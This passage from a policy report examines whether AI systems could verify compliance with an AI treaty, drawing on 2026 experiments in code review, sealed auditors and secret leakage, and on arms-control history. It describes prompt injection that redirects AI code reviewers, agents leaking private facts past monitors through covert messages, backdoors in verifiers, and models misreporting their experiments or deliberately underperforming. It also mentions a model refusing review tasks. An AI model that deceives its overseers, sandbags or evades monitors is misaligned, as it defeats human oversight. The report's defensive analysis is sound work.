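An agreement would need to license a more capable verifier only if existing models verified compliance poorly. Nobody appears to have tested an AI system on treaty verification, so the evidence comes from proxy tasks. Researchers have asked models to find security flaws that an attacker planted, to audit private code, and to keep a secret while writing about something else. Most of this work dates from 2026. It covers accuracy and leakage fairly well but hardly examines whether the reviewing model is honest.

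### Finding flaws that someone has hidden

The largest of these experiments, *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used six AI attackers to plant exploitable flaws in real maintenance work on 14 open-source software libraries, which produced 1,088 working attacks. Each attacker also wrote an input that would crash the flawed program. Three AI reviewers then examined the code without seeing that input. They were told that most changes were safe and that they should repair any that were not. The researchers then ran the input again and counted the flaw as missed if the program still crashed, regardless of what the reviewer had reported.

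| Reviewer | Flaws caught | Missed in a single change | Missed in a history of 50 to 199 changes | Misses that left the code alone | Misses that repaired the wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 8% | 24% | 125 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 7% | 17% | 98 | 20 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 91% | 3% | 19% | 21 | 79 |

The reviewers did much worse with long histories, but the two columns are not strictly comparable because the tasks also differed. A paired test isolates the effect of having more to read. Sonnet 5 reviewed the same 143 flaws twice and caught 90% when it saw only the relevant changes, but 80% when it saw the whole history. A treaty reviewer at a large company would have to review far more than 199 changes.

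Many misses happened because the reviewer never looked at the right lines. In the long histories, Sonnet 5 had opened none of the planted lines in 38% of its misses, and GPT-6-Sol in 36%. Reviewers also did better when they ran the code. On one group of single changes, Opus 4.8 caught about 94% of the flaws when it ran code and about 70% when it only read it. Running the project's existing tests didn't help, because the flawed code usually passed them. These are associations and may not be causal, because a reviewer that already suspects something will test more.

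An inspector needs a reviewer to flag a flaw, not repair it, and by that standard GPT-6-Sol did better than its 91% repair rate suggests. It left the code alone for only 21 flaws, or 2%. In its other 79 misses, it rejected the change but repaired the wrong part. About nine in ten of those reports never mentioned the planted code, so they would have sent human inspectors to the wrong place. A reviewer that objected to every change would also get a perfect score by this standard, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes.

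This task is easier than a treaty reviewer's in one respect. A flaw of this kind crashes the program, so a reviewer can test for a suspected flaw by trying to trigger the crash. A treaty reviewer has no such test, because code for a better training method runs without crashing, and whether it counts as restricted research depends on a definition that nobody has written yet. A list of approved methods would make the two tasks more alike.

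### What the false-alarm rate does to the workload

Suppose that 10 of a million code changes are violations, and that a reviewer catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted changes. It raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. In general,

share of flags that are real = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of changes that are violations, c is the catch rate and f is the share of permitted changes that the reviewer wrongly flags. Here the answer is about 1%. The table shows how the result depends on f, if an inspector spends two hours on each flag and works eight hours a day.

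| Permitted changes wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Working days to check every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 250 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 0.01% | 25,000 |

The company in the earlier example, whose engineers submit 5,000 changes a day, would take 200 days to produce a million changes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, checking everything the reviewer flagged would take slightly more than one full-time inspector. That seems tolerable, though an inspector who has dismissed 99 flags in a row may well dismiss the hundredth. At 10%, the company would need 125 inspectors.

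The catch rate has much less effect on the workload. Lowering it from 99% to the 85% that Sonnet 5 achieved would miss one or two of the ten violations and hardly change the number of flags. The false-alarm rate therefore matters most for staffing, but it has not been measured. Yang and colleagues point out that the unaltered changes in their projects would make suitable harmless examples. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, testers would have to run about 3,000 permitted changes without a false flag.

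### Shared blind spots

Repeated chances to catch a violator could make up for a weak classifier, as described earlier, but only if its misses are independent. With 500 prohibited queries and a 1% chance of detecting each, the chance of catching at least one would then be

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

Suppose instead that the classifier misses every query from half of all projects, because of the queries' subject or phrasing, and catches 2% of queries from the other half. The average detection rate is still 1%, but the chance of catching a given project falls to about 50%. More queries cannot raise that chance, because the classifier would miss those from the first half of projects too. If it missed every query from nine projects in ten, the chance would be at most 10%.

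In the code-review experiment, the reviewers' mistakes overlapped more than chance would predict. Sonnet 5 missed 14.3% of the 1,088 flaws, Opus 4.8 missed 10.9% and GPT-6-Sol missed 9.2%. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have missed the same flaw only once or twice (about 0.14% of the time). They all missed 28 of the flaws. Some flaws were harder to catch than others, and a violator would presumably try to produce the hard kind.

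The two Anthropic models overlapped most in the flaws they missed. On one group of single changes, their agreement scored 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. In the long histories, no pair of reviewers scored above 0.24. GPT-6-Sol, from a different company, caught 69% of the flaws that Sonnet 5 missed. Using both would have left about 4% of the flaws undetected, compared with 14% for Sonnet 5 alone. If their errors had been independent, using both would have left about 1% undetected.

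This is encouraging for an agreement between two countries, since each would probably want to supply its own reviewer anyway. But all three reviewers in the experiment were American, so there is no direct evidence of how much an American and a Chinese model's blind spots would overlap. A second reviewer also adds false alarms if inspectors have to follow up on everything either reviewer flags.

### Evidence written to mislead

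The party under inspection writes most of what an AI reviewer reads, including the comments that explain the code. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026), a paper on automated tools that search code for security flaws, cites a 2026 study by Thornton that tested eight models on code with comments claiming it was safe. The comments had no significant overall effect on detection, but they caused 28 misses. In a separate test, a comment of this kind caused a tool called RepoAudit to drop a genuine finding in one of three runs.

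An average effect near zero would reassure a company that wants to find most of its bugs more than a government worried about one important violation, because the other side needs only one of those 28 cases. The two results also come from different programming languages and models, so neither is conclusive about how a treaty reviewer would behave.

Researchers have shown that instructions planted in the inspected files can redirect AI code reviewers, including one of Anthropic's. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* recommends treating everything in the inspected code as data and never as an instruction. Codex Security, a commercial tool, follows this rule and dismisses a suspected flaw only on evidence from the source code itself. The rule is hard to enforce because a language model takes in instructions and data as the same kind of text.

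### Whether the reviewer itself is honest

One of Scher's conditions for AI code review is that the reviewer must not be trying to sabotage verification. No published experiment appears to measure this. The reviewers in the code-review experiment had no reason to hide a flaw, so their misses were probably mistakes. Sonnet 5 also refused to review 13 of the 1,088 attacks, even when asked repeatedly. Refusals are at least visible, so an agreement could treat any change the reviewer refuses to review as unreviewed.

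A capable model's account of its own work can be unreliable. In Epoch AI's test of automated research, described earlier, two models wrote misleading reports about their own experiments. Researchers have also shown that language models can deliberately underperform on tests. Neither result shows that a model would cover up another party's violation.

Ordinary accuracy tests are a poor way to measure an AI reviewer's reliability. Inspectors could plant known violations and count how many the reviewer reported, but the count would be informative only if the reviewer treated planted cases like real ones. A model with a hidden bias towards its maker's country could judge thousands of routine cases correctly and still get a crucial one wrong. Cankaya's design for data centres offers partial protection, because a false answer from one side's model would conflict with the answer from the other side's.

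Lie detection for people has a longer but discouraging history. American intelligence agencies still rely on the polygraph despite the doubts mentioned earlier, for which Scher cites a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, so decades of official use are not evidence of accuracy. An AI lie detector would need its own validation, ideally on people with strong reasons to lie and perhaps training in lying, because good results on laboratory volunteers would be weak evidence of how well it works on the staff of a covert state project.

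### A sealed auditor that answers true or false

The closest experiment to an AI verifier of secret material comes from ARIA, a British research funding agency. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, placed an AI auditor inside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor described earlier, and let it inspect code that the questioner could not see. An audit works like this:

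1. The owner of the code calculates a hash of every file, which fixes the version under audit.
2. The owner sets a limit on the number of questions, for example 40, and on how many times the auditor may request material for each one, for example 50.
3. The questioner, itself an AI system, asks something that has a true-or-false answer, such as whether the code implements a published method.
4. The auditor searches and reads the files, checking each against its hash.
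5. It answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else.
6. Both the owner and the auditor sign a running record of what the auditor read. The questioner receives a signed certificate of the answer without the reasoning behind it.

Rowstron tested an AI auditor on the published code of 21 computer science papers, checking five general properties of each while treating the code as secret. As a control, Rowstron also gave the auditor the wrong code for a paper. The auditor correctly told matching code from mismatched code.

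That shows the arrangement can work on ordinary software, but checking compliance with a treaty would be much harder. Code from a different paper differs from the right code almost everywhere, whereas a violation might be a few lines in a large, otherwise permitted project. The papers' authors had also published their code voluntarily and had no reason to mislead an auditor.

Rowstron accepts that the auditor has to read the files and so cannot be shielded from misleading instructions inside them. The design relies instead on the signed record, which would later prove that the owner had supplied the file containing those instructions. However, only the owner can decrypt the detailed version of that record. A court could order a company to decrypt it. Two governments would need to agree beforehand on when a state had to open its records, and would need some way to respond if it refused.

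The prototype also had to compromise on its choice of model. A small model can run entirely inside the protected environment, but Rowstron found that detailed analysis currently often needs a leading commercial model. Using one means sending parts of the code to the company that runs the model, which no government would accept for a rival's inspection. Chips such as the H100, which can run larger models in a protected mode, may eventually solve this problem for companies, but not for rival governments that distrust the chip's maker.

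### Secrets that escape through ordinary answers

Each reply has four possible answers and therefore carries at most two bits, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron needs the limit because a hostile questioner could use a series of true-or-false questions to extract a secret one bit at a time. Eighty bits is far too little to copy a model or a large program, but the cap would have to cover all audits together, since four sessions could in principle reveal a 256-bit secret key.

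Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm, because parties who coordinate can use the few bits they have to convey the facts that matter most. A single true-or-false answer could reveal whether a particular building is used for military work. The content of the questions therefore matters as well as the number of bits leaked. Rowstron's questioner bases each question on the previous answer. In the design by Shumailov and colleagues, both sides agree on the exact question beforehand, which is safer in this respect but makes it harder to follow up a suspicion.

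Free-text answers are harder to control, even when the model is told to be discreet. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them to write a short story. A guesser then tried to identify the word. One model with the secret "violin" avoided the word but described a slender stringed instrument made of glowing wood. Leakage reached 79% in the main test, and telling the models to avoid hints did not eliminate it.

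Leakage also depended on model size. Models with three or eight billion parameters showed no leakage, but in two separate families it jumped to 83–84% at 12 billion parameters and above. If that pattern holds for other tasks, the models best able to understand a rival's code may also be the least discreet when writing about it. A story gives a model much more freedom than an inspection report, so these percentages should not be applied directly to inspections.

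*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refused to reveal a secret in its instructions, its harmless outputs on other tasks carried some information about the secret's value. The paper concludes that training models to be discreet and filtering their outputs is not enough, and that a guarantee may require mathematical limits on how the model generates text.

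In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents whose messages look normal and lead to normal results but disclose private facts that the task doesn't require. General-purpose monitors did little better than chance. A monitor that already knew the agent's rule for choosing messages scored 0.645 on a single message and 0.972 on 16 messages studied together, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Inspectors would rarely know this rule in advance.

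The same study supports using a fixed format. When the researchers restricted the agent to a standard set of messages, the receiver could still make every decision correctly. The information these messages could still leak about an evenly balanced private fact was at most twice the rate at which the system assigned cases to the wrong message, even if the sender and receiver secretly shared a key. Duddu and He likewise warn that secure hardware does not stop a model from leaking a secret through its answers, so their prototype checks each answer.

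Another approach is to accept some disclosure but ensure that the data's owner can see it. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that must record the exact content, recipient and stated reason before anything derived from a user's data leaves the protected environment. In a demonstration, a web page tricked an AI agent into sending out a user's secret. The user could not tell this from the agent's reply, but the log showed exactly what the agent had sent. On a benchmark that requires frequent contact with outside services, the logging increased task time by about 0.5%.

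The log shows a leak only after it has happened. The owner would also miss the subtler leaks just described, because they would see the words without recognising what they gave away. Shiina and colleagues assume that the service provider avoids misconduct that users could detect, because it fears losing their trust, but an intelligence agency might accept the embarrassment of being caught to get a valuable secret.

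*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes recent work on minimal disclosure that demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. Daley cautions that this work does not show whether a whole inspection system could keep the evidence of compliance separate from other secrets when a state is trying to extract them, and calls for tests with repeated queries and with data combined from several sources.

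### What zero-knowledge oversight can achieve

Ideally, a verifier would learn only whether a rule had been followed. Zero-knowledge proofs, described earlier, can already achieve this for rules that a program can check by itself, such as a limit on the total compute in a training run. But many questions about AI research need outside judgement. For example, a panel of experts might have to decide whether an unfamiliar method would advance general-purpose AI.

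Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that no method can keep the secret in every case of this second kind. Their argument uses an imaginary table in which each row is a possible secret and each column is a test that only an outside source can answer. A secret is valid if it passes every test. With ten tests and 1,024 possible secrets, and results that are as random as coin tosses, each secret has a one in 1,024 chance of being valid, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is. A real case would have far too many rows for anyone to search. The proof then runs as follows:

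1. In one situation, an honest prover holds a valid secret, and the verifier should accept its claim.
2. In another, no valid secret exists. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that it passed every test, and sends exactly the messages that an honest prover would have sent. The verifier should reject this claim.
3. The two situations differ only in that one row. Unless the verifier asks the outside source about the row, it sees the same thing both times and cannot accept one claim while rejecting the other.
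4. To ask about the row, the verifier has to name it, and the name is the secret.

The result holds even if the verifier has far more time than the original computation took, and even under a weak privacy standard that only prohibits the verifier from recovering a complete valid secret. It also extends to debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can disclose it. If only one knows it, the other debater and the judge together are in the same position as the single verifier in the proof.

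The proof assumes that the outside answers are random, with no pattern that a cleverer method could use. It shows that some checks cannot be private, but not which practical checks can be. Expert judgements do have patterns. For example, a panel that has approved one method will probably approve a near copy. Treaty designers might therefore find private checks for particular rules, but they should not expect one technique to cover every rule that needs judgement.

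Chiesa and colleagues also show how to avoid the problem by having the outside source sign each of its answers. The prover consults the source in private, collects the signed answers, and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a genuine set of answers showing compliance. The verifier never sees the questions. The method works for every computation of the kind they study, and checking the proof can take much less time than repeating the computation. It relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can find two different records with the same hash.

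It also relies on the signer, which could be the panel itself for expert judgements, or secure hardware such as Rowstron's sealed auditor for a database or an AI model. The signer must give only genuine answers, keep the signing key safe and see every question, including any secret code in it. The two governments would still have to agree on a person or machine they both trusted with that material.

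## What arms control history suggests about accepting human and AI inspectors

Governments have negotiated over foreign inspectors for about a century, and historians have documented many of the reasons governments refused them. No arms control treaty appears to have used an AI system as an inspector, so history can only suggest which of those reasons would apply to an AI inspector.

### The 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections

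The nearest precedent for an AI moratorium is the pause in nuclear testing that the United States and the Soviet Union began in 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes many hurried tests in the months before the pause took effect. AI developers might similarly rush to finish training runs after a moratorium is announced but before it starts. Doubts about verification troubled the test ban talks, and the pause ended after nearly three years when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

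By early 1963, the best-known disagreement over a nuclear test ban was how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Instruments outside Soviet territory could detect tests in the air and the oceans, but they could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It lowered its demand to ten visits a year and then to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only three.

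Suppose that 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year, that five of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three visits would give a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give 55%. Seismology can help estimate such figures, but it cannot determine whether 28% or 55% is enough. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records disagreement within President Kennedy's administration about how many inspections it needed.

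In April the Western governments proposed a compromise, reportedly 30 inspections over seven years (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*). Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw even his existing offer. Kennedy wrote in *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan* that it would be awkward to agree on a number before resolving other questions about verification. The treaty that the governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors.

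The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues in a history of nuclear verification that what counts as "adequate" verification is a political judgement. As Daley summarises it, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, because instruments have detection limits and cheating has drawbacks. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some exploit real uncertainty. For example, a state could in principle muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be to do secretly.

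Daley expects the same contest over AI. Governments would have to decide how large a hidden training run they must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. Opponents of any agreement could present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification had failed, but some objections would be serious. For example, public inventories leave roughly a million AI chips unexplained, which is a large gap by any political standard.

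### The trade-off between transparency and security

Gallagher's account emphasises domestic politics. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that domestic politics cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could always satisfy a rival's hawks by letting inspectors see enough. They think states refuse because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn how to win a war against the state they inspect.

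In their model, one state might secretly arm while another watches. If the watching state relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold when

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k.

The right-hand side is what a cheater expects to gain in one period, where k is the cost of trying, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is how much better off the cheater would be after succeeding than after being caught and punished. The left-hand side is what the cheater could lose, where S is the total benefit that the two states get from the deal, τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and δ is the weight the states give to the future.

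As an invented example, suppose that δ is close to 1, λ is 10%, k is 1 and S is 20. If G is 50, the watching state needs only an 11% chance of detection. If G is 150, it needs 67%, and if G is 250, even certain detection is not enough. The required chance of detection rises with G, and a government that expected superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage would assign a very high value to G, so a rival would need much better monitoring to deter it. Daley similarly warns that a state expecting a lasting lead may have no interest in being monitored at all.

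When a state's own intelligence is too weak to verify a deal, it needs inspectors. The deal must then also ensure that what the inspectors learn does not give their government too large a military advantage. Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because shipyards built them in the open over several years and spies could easily count them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain's stocks of war material were so low that the head of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and Britain refused inspectors partly because its safety depended on keeping these shortages secret.

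Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The places they most wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American officials mostly took Iraq's resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. AI inspectors could make the same mistake if a government refused to open an intelligence agency's data centre.

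The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. It later proposed intrusive inspections with access to only one missile production plant. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Americans understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this plan. Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them.

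Inspection rights may not last. Inspections under the 1987 INF Treaty ended after a fixed period, and states later abandoned the treaty itself. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. An AI moratorium lasting decades would have to survive similar changes in relations between states.

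### Which technologies states have managed to control

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets an inspector might discover.

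| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements relied on satellites, and later also on inspections | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles: agreements used restricted inspections or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology, cyber weapons, drones and satellites: almost no agreements |

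Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group a "dead zone" because inspectors would need to see a great deal and would learn too much. The main exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but still has no standing system for verifying compliance. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory may contain valuable trade secrets. Daley notes that negotiations on a verification protocol also failed because of disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, so the technology was only part of the problem.

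Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because nuclear plants are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. They also valued inspections as a way to show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after they had caused harm. But their forecast is about limits on military AI. A moratorium would ban all training above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not need to know whether a large training run was military or civilian.

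Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles in the 1930s, which would have been easier to verify than a limit on tanks but would have deprived the civilian economy of cars and lorries. A moratorium on AI development would be a milder version of such a ban because people could keep using existing AI models.

A broad ban does not solve the secrecy problem. Daley places large AI data centres between missile silos and fermenters. The data centres are conspicuous, but the same chips may serve a chatbot company and an intelligence agency. Restricted research seems much more like the fermenter, since harmless and prohibited work can use the same laptops, people and code.

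A technology can also move from one group to another. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s, when military missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites, but the superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that it mattered more that military missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets stayed at well-known launch centres. If the second explanation is right, governments should do more than improve their sensors. They could also make permitted AI work look different from prohibited work, for instance by removing from inference sites the fast networks that large training runs need.

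### Who inspects whom in 31 agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015 and their 99 mechanisms for verifying compliance. Two teams analysed it during a two-day event in April 2026. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, count 31 agreements, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 33, and neither team explains the difference.

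The database distinguishes three kinds of inspector: the parties themselves, a body created by the treaty, and an existing body. Of the 61 mechanisms in agreements between two parties, 58 have the parties inspect each other. Of the 38 in agreements with more parties, about 20 have the parties inspect each other, about 10 use a new body and about 8 use an existing one. This makes practical sense, since mutual visits are much harder to organise among a hundred governments than between two.

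Institutions seem especially important when one party suspects another. They carry out nine of the 13 "challenge" verifications, although they account for only about a fifth of all mechanisms. They also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as parties inspecting each other. Institutions tend to get access to whole areas, whereas parties look closely at particular items. All ten clauses that protect a state's own surveillance, such as its satellites, are in bilateral agreements.

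These counts have several limits:

- They cover only agreements that governments accepted, so they cannot show which inspection proposals caused talks to fail.
- Several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so 99 mechanisms are far fewer than 99 independent cases.
- A mechanism counts once however often inspectors use it, even if nobody ever has, as with challenge inspections for chemical weapons.
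- They do not measure whether a mechanism caught anyone.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest verification system in each of three areas (preventing new nuclear states, limiting American and Russian weapons, and banning tests) had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. This record leaves out any violations that nobody discovered. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. International inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb.

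Baker also found that each of the strongest verification systems grew out of a weaker one. Nuclear inspectors began with research reactors and later covered whole countries, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete verification system for AI that governments can expand quickly. That advice suits a gradual agreement better than a moratorium, which would need strong verification from the start.

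The two Uppsala teams draw different lessons for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate, with continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud services, and visits to investigate anomalies. Chennery and colleagues want governments to oversee their own companies first, while preparing for an international body. If the United States and China led a deal, history suggests that each would at first send its own inspectors and probably use its own AI tools.

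### Whether better analysis makes agreement harder

Daley's article of August 2026 applies the trade-off to AI inspectors. Its example is a US-Chinese agreement to declare and monitor all training runs above a certain size. An AI inspector that was better at detecting hidden runs would also be better at working out other things from the same records. Routine compliance reports, taken together, might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing supply is. The monitoring state could combine these with satellite images, job advertisements and trade data.

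Daley describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears such inferences shares less, so the other side is less certain that it complies. The other side's politicians then demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. A better monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

Suppose, for example, that each kind of record a state shares adds ten percentage points to the chance of detecting a violation, and the other side insists on a 60% chance. The state must then share six kinds of record, so a deal is possible if it can safely share eight. Now suppose that better AI raises the gain to 15 points per kind of record, so that four kinds are enough, but also extracts more secrets from each. A deal is still possible if the state can now safely share five kinds, but if it can safely share only three, the better AI has made a deal impossible.

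Daley's conclusion therefore depends on whether AI gets better at inferring secrets faster than it gets better at detecting violations. Nobody appears to have measured either trend for treaty evidence. Inferring secrets may have the advantage, though, because a state can store old records and reanalyse them years later with a better model.

Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that programmers can write code that, unlike a person, keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and that both sides can inspect every byte of it. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the basic idea by jointly inspecting code and then running it on private data from several organisations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that people could not do this work without special tools anyway.

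The reply is persuasive about memory, since a sealed verifier that can give only a few fixed answers should carry away less information than an engineer who has spent a month reading a rival's code. It is less persuasive about judgement if the verifier is a language model, because both sides can inspect the software around the model but cannot confirm from its parameters that it will judge every case correctly.

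Forgetting also doesn't stop the findings themselves from revealing information. If a company receives a finding each time it changes its code, anyone who sees the dates can tell how fast it is working. Daley adds that safeguards in the inspection system cannot limit what intelligence agencies work out from other sources. Harack's proposal also faces the conflict described earlier between open inspection and secret tests. Harack's solution is the jointly verified data centre from the Oxford-led report, because existing commercial equipment was not designed to resist the United States or China.

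The missile treaty suggests that the feedback loop is not inevitable. Under that treaty, a sensor provided evidence on one narrow question, and both governments accepted the remaining doubt. However, it is much easier to define whether a missile belongs to a banned type than whether new code would advance general-purpose AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a paper on military AI, calls human oversight critical until states agree on formal definitions of prohibited capabilities. States would probably accept AI inspectors first for questions with definite answers, such as whether a site ran an approved model.

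Daley proposes measures that would slow the loop but not end it. The main one is "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Daley also wants the two sides to agree in advance on what kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who funds the tests, and have independent researchers repeat them. An expert panel could keep sensitive methods secret while publishing how uncertain the results were. This might make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical objection whenever a deal came close, if both sides trusted the panel.

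### Building and owning a shared verifier

Rivals would still have to decide whose AI system to use. The simplest arrangement is for each government to supply its own model and compare the results, as in Cankaya's design for data centres. But each would need to make sure the other's model could not leak secrets, and people would have to resolve disagreements between the models.

The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, dealt with a similar problem. Observers could use only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own for the observers to use. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites these rules as a way to restrict what a verifier learns. For an AI verifier, the equivalent would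 be to run the visitor's model on machines that the host supplied and both sides had checked. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can measure a camera's resolution but have no similarly simple way to measure what a language model can infer.

Alternatively, the governments could build one verifier together. Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of joint research: that it advances AI in general, helps a rival catch up, exposes sensitive information or gives someone a chance to do harm. They judge research on verification less risky than sharing computing infrastructure or testing models together. Verification research need not make AI more capable, and taking part in it could lead both sides to trust the result.

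The danger they identify is a hidden backdoor that lets its maker appear to comply. They suggest developing the system in the open and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. This should work well for ordinary software but less well for a language model, because a backdoor in its parameters is harder to find. Jointly building a capable AI verifier would also involve shared infrastructure and testing, the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier. Starting from an existing public model would at least avoid teaching a rival how to train a better one.

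An international body could own the verifier. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party that revealed only whether a state was complying would, in principle, remove the trade-off. But both sides would have to believe that it will report violations and that spies will not infiltrate it. Spies did infiltrate the Iraq inspections, and an AI system would give them a new target. Someone who secretly altered one model could affect every inspection that used it, whereas recruiting one human inspector would affect only that person's visits.

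Updating an AI inspector would reopen the negotiation, because both governments would have to approve each new version, and a government that feared detection could refuse. If the rules let the old version continue in the meantime, inspections would go on but become less effective. If the rules required an approved update by a certain date, either government could stop inspections by withholding approval. Choosing between these rules is a political decision, as was the number of test-ban inspections in 1963.

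American and Chinese researchers have begun to discuss these questions together. In their paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues examine how to turn general goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims, and how to do verification research that both countries would trust. The Cold War offers precedents. American and Soviet scientists worked together on a Joint Verification Experiment that helped later nuclear agreements. A Group of Scientific Experts developed and tested methods for verifying a comprehensive test ban before governments had agreed on one, but the group's work took two decades. Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI, starting with separate national exercises if necessary.

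Official talks have more modest aims. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US and Chinese governments discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, despite mistrust and accusations of AI theft. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that the US Vice President, JD Vance, has said he does not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might continue. Verification would directly address that concern about China. But Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports no clear consensus on how far proven, ready-to-use equipment would affect political decisions.

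### Monitoring tools and repression

Governments could also use verification tools against their own people. Scher acknowledges that verification mechanisms could be used for harm. The risk varies a good deal between mechanisms. A chip register contains little information about individuals, but software that monitors employees handles much more, as does a classifier that scans every conversation with an AI model. A government could retrain such a classifier to detect political dissent instead of restricted research. Some governments can probably do this already, but a treaty could give them a respectable reason to install the tools everywhere.

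Most of the proposed safeguards protect states and companies from outsiders. A sealed verifier can stop a foreign inspector from learning a company's secrets, but it does not protect an engineer whose own government receives the list of flagged conversations. If both sides had to approve every version of the classifier, a government could not secretly change the one used for the treaty, though it could still run another alongside it.

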